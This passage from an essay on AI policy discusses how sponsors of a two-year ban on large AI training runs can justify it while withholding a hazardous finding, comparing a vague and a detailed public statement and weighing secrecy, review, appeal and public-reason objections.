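Publishing a hash of a short finding can reveal the finding. Suppose it is one line naming two training methods that are dangerous in combination. If there are 100 well-known methods, they make only 4,950 pairs, and an attacker who guessed the wording could hash every version on a laptop and see which one matched the published hash. The sponsors can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it and keeping that string secret until they release the finding.

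A hash also can't show that the finding was true or that it justified a two-year ban, since a file full of programming errors can be hashed like any other. The sponsors could publish hashes of ten predictions and later reveal only the one that came true, so they would have to say at the start what each hash was for. A hash doesn't force anyone to release anything either, and leaving a sealed copy with a court would deal with that better.

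### Two statements about the training ban

The sponsors might announce the ban like this:

> The government has banned large AI training runs for two years. Credible evidence shows that they are a serious threat to public safety. Leading experts have examined this evidence and agree that a ban is necessary. For security reasons we can't say more, but we will keep the matter under review.

Or they might publish this:

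> The Training Runs Act forbids AI training runs above 10²⁶ operations for two years from 1 March. We are withholding one experimental finding because it would help people reproduce a danger. No contract or classification order prevents its release. Published evidence supports making companies report large runs and delaying those runs for six months. For any longer delay we rely on the finding, which supports the conclusion that a run above the limit has at least a 20% chance of producing a system that would help a small group kill more than 10,000 people. The finding doesn't show how long defences will take. Two years is our own estimate, and we have published our reasoning. The legislature decided in a public vote that a 10% chance of harm on this scale justifies a two-year ban, because inspections alone might miss the danger. A court appointed seven scientists, listed below, to read the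 finding. Two do paid work for AI companies, and none work for us. Six agreed with the conclusion, and the seventh thought the experiment was too small to support it. Nobody repeated the experiment. We consulted no other panel. Companies can appeal to the Technology Tribunal, whose judges can read the finding and lift the ban. Anyone can ask the tribunal to review the secrecy. A new panel will examine the finding after one year, and the ban will end if the panel doesn't confirm the conclusion.

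Both statements could be true of the same ban.

| Item | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy and the reason for it | Admits secrecy, but "security reasons" could mean a hazard, a contract or classification | Identifies a hazard, which the tribunal can check |
| Conclusion and dependence | "A serious threat", with no hint of what the public evidence would support | Gives the conclusion and the weaker rules that don't need the finding |
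| Value judgement | Hidden in "serious" and "necessary" | Gives a threshold that voters can call too low |
| Reviewers | "Leading experts", who might all work for the sponsors | Gives their names, who appointed them, their interests and the reason for the dissent |
| Criteria and legal basis | "Large" | Gives the limit and the statute |
| Appeal | None | A tribunal that can read the finding |
| Date | "Under review", so nobody can complain that the review is late | A new panel after one year, with the ban ending by default |

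After the first statement, the company with the shelved project could do little except accuse the sponsors of bad faith. After the second, it still can't check the experiment, but it has several points it can contest. It could publish evidence that small experiments of this general kind often mislead, which would support the dissenting scientist. It could also campaign for a higher threshold, or argue that defences will be ready in a year.

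Sponsors of a restriction have an obvious reason to leave out any dissent and the fact that nobody repeated the experiment behind it, since their opponents will quote both. The legislature would therefore have to require these disclosures before anyone has a finding to defend.

### Helping an attacker

Every extra sentence might also help someone who wants to cause the harm. They would learn from the second statement that an experiment exists, that it concerns mass killing and that the danger may begin near 10²⁶ operations. Facts that are harmless separately can reveal more together. If five of the seven scientists are virologists, for example, the reader can guess that the system would help people make a virus.

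Most of the list, though, isn't about the danger. An attacker gains nothing from knowing what risk the legislature will accept or where companies can appeal, and would learn the size limit anyway because companies have to obey it. The objection applies mainly to the conclusion, the reason for the dissent and the reviewers' identities. The sponsors could say "mass casualties" without giving a number, choose reviewers from many fields, or wait until the ban ends to publish their names.

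Each of these weakens the public case. If the sponsors won't give a number, citizens can't tell whether the danger exceeds the threshold. The sponsors should therefore accept something in exchange, such as a shorter ban or more outside reviewers. They also shouldn't decide alone which sentences are too dangerous to publish. For a ban, a court should decide. Under SB 53, a developer explains a redaction only as far as the reasons for it permit, and the redaction clause doesn't say who checks whether the developer has judged that limit honestly.

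If even the outline is too dangerous to publish, the sponsors can't meet the standard for a two-year ban and must accept a weaker rule. If the finding is correct, that could be a terrible mistake. A short emergency order, approved by a court that has read the finding, would reduce the danger without letting the sponsors impose the full ban on their word alone.

### Satisfying a strict theorist

A strict theorist of public reason could still reject the ban after reading the second statement, since the finding remains secret. The reviewers' attestation may be accessible, but it probably isn't shareable, because some citizens won't accept it as a reason at all.

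She could also worry that the second statement will be too persuasive. *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, 2020) argues that people may come to see decisions made with AI as legitimate if officials publish justifications for them, even without disclosing the whole process. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) suggests that where nobody can explain each decision of an AI system, "credible substitutes", such as short letters giving reasons and a way to contest the outcome, can help people accept its authority. Both papers are about legitimacy in Weber's sense, as something people believe in. If the same is true of bans, a well-written statement could win support for a ban that rests on a faulty experiment.

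No wording can remove this danger, but the list reduces it somewhat by requiring the sponsors to publish facts that count against them, such as the dissent. A theorist who still thinks the ban illegitimate will presumably want the legislature to enact the weaker rule instead, which the second statement describes. She can also admit that disclosure makes the wrong smaller, just as someone who believes that every trial should be open can admit that a trial with one closed session is fairer than a secret one.
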